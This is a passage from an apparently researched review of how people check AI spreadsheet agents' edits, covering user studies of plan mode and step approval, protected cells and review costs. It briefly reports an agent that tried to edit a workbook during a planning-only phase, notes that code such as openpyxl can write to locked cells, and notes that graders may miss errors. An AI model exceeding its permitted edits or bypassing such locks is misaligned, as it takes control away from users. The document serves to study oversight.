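Models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025), most AI models correctly priced a granite wall at £1,934.40, but Mistral and an old version of GPT-4 both gave £2,683.20. The extra £748.80 is what counting the labour twice would add. If one of these two models had checked the other by repeating the calculation, they would have agreed on the wrong price. These were early models and the task is now easy, but two newer models could still misread a harder request in the same way.

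Better agents may also need better checkers. Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUET* that a weak agent often fails in obvious ways, while a strong one can produce plausible work whose errors need closer inspection. Their method improves an agent and its AI grader in alternate rounds, and both did better on all four tests, including SpreadsheetBench. Because the agent learns from the grader's scores, an error that the grader never detects could persist through every round. The researchers chose the best version of each using a separate set of tasks with known answers.

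Fixed rules are useful for checking edits because they don't depend on how a model interprets the request. Cheng suggests running automatic formula checks on an AI system's output before the user sees it, and returning any problems to the system for correction. A program that compares formulas will report that Sales!B8 has changed to 700, whether or not the agent intended the change.

### Studies of people checking AI work

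The newest user study, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), tested a plan mode for Excel with 24 people who regularly used spreadsheets and knew how formulas work. Each person did one task in plan mode and a similar one with an agent that edited the workbook immediately. Half made a budget and a schedule, while the others chose a holiday and a film from large lists. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

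| Average per task | Plan mode | Direct edits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Messages from the user | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Messages asking for changes to the finished work | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Share of requirements first stated after the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |

People preferred plan mode on most measures, but the finished workbooks were much the same with or without it. The agent's questions seem to have helped more than the plan did. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 participants asked for any change to the first plan, and only two edited the plan itself.

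The study can't show whether plans prevent errors. Because a personal budget has no single right version, the researchers compared what the workbooks contained and did not check whether the formulas were correct. They also limited plans to seven one-sentence steps without technical details. This made the plans easy to read, but such plans would not reveal an incomplete total.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested having users approve each step of an AI agent's work. Their Excel agent, PISTA, pauses whenever it changes data or formulas. It explains the step, shows the formula and the cells involved, and lets the user correct just that step. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used PISTA for one task and an ordinary agent for another. Each task had a correct answer and took up to 15 minutes.

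People completed 53% of the required parts with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent. The number of problems found per session was 2.12 with PISTA and 1.75 without it, though some of those came from the tool rather than the user. People also explained the agent's work in more detail when they had followed it step by step, a statistically significant difference.

In the PISTA study, participants understood the work better and felt more in control, but they completed about the same amount of it correctly. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Sabouri and colleagues go further than these results support when they conclude that a review afterwards comes too late and that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as an agent makes them. Approving steps may also make people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to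 be as thorough".

A list of changed cells may not be enough to check an edit. In a smaller preliminary study with eight people, the software highlighted every cell that a step had affected, but four participants said they still couldn't see how it had calculated the values. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later steps.

Appearance can also distract reviewers. *TEN* (2025) describes a study in which 21 spreadsheet users checked and corrected tables made by an AI system. In pilot sessions, people often judged the tables by fonts, spacing or the number of formulas, none of which would reveal a wrong figure.

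### Plans, edit limits and protected cells

Plan modes, edit limits and protected cells can prevent some bad edits, so that nobody has to find them later. They restrict the agent at different points:

| Method | What it prevents | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | Work on the wrong task or with wrong assumptions | Faulty formulas | 1.6 minutes more per task in Kumar and colleagues' study |
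| Approval of each step | Later steps that build on a mistake the user has noticed | Mistakes the user approves | The user must stay until the work is finished |
| Edit limits | Changes outside the permitted area | Wrong changes inside it | Someone has to define the area |
| Protected cells | Overwritten formulas | Wrong inputs | Someone has to unlock cells for legitimate changes |

A limit on an agent works better if the software enforces it. Kumar and colleagues first gave one agent instructions for both planning and editing, and it sometimes tried to edit the workbook during planning. They then used a separate planning agent with no editing tools. Chi and colleagues told their agent to make the smallest necessary edit, but an agent can misjudge what is necessary.

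The owner of the sales workbook could lock all the formulas and leave only the units, price and cost rate editable. An agent working through Excel could then raise the price but could not replace the revenue formula with a typed number. Excel's sheet protection also blocks new rows unless the owner allows them. If the owner does allow them and a new region's row falls outside the total's range, the agent can't extend the locked formula to include it, even if it detects the problem. Protection is weaker against code that edits the saved file, because a library such as openpyxl can write to a locked cell.

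A spreadsheet program can also have built-in restrictions. In Kale, for example, a formula can't refer to part of a column, so a total can't stop one row short.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A common objection is that a full check takes so long that people might as well do the work themselves. Figures for professional inspection support this. Aurigemma and Panko put a commercial inspection at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five, which is more time than any agent saves on a single edit.

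An agent can still save time if the inspection is lighter. Software inspectors can read about 100 lines of code an hour before they start to miss many more errors. The median workbook in Powell and colleagues' audit had between 105 and 193 different formulas, so one person checking 100 formulas an hour would need one to two hours. If an agent builds a workbook of that size in 30 minutes and an expert would need five hours to build it, the agent saves at least two and a half hours, minus the time needed for corrections.

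How much time an AI system saves on a small edit to a large workbook, such as updating a price, depends on whether the reviewer can check only what changed. Software can compare every formula with the saved copy in seconds, so the reviewer reads only the differences. Changing a few inputs to test the results takes a few more minutes. Without a saved copy, the reviewer may have to search the whole workbook for one altered formula, which would take longer than typing the new price by hand.

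The objection also compares an agent's checked work with a person's unchecked work. People make mistakes too, so an important workbook needs checking whoever edits it, and only the extra checking that an agent's edit needs is a disadvantage of using the agent.

A reviewer who didn't write a formula may have extra checking to do, because they have to work out what it does. Thorne and Collins argue that AI lets people produce formulas they have never understood, and so weakens the judgement that informal checking relies on. They cite research in which people with more confidence in AI did less critical thinking when they used it. Someone who built the sales workbook themselves would know why revenue depends on Sales!B8, but someone whose agent built it would have to find that out before noticing that 700 is in the wrong place.
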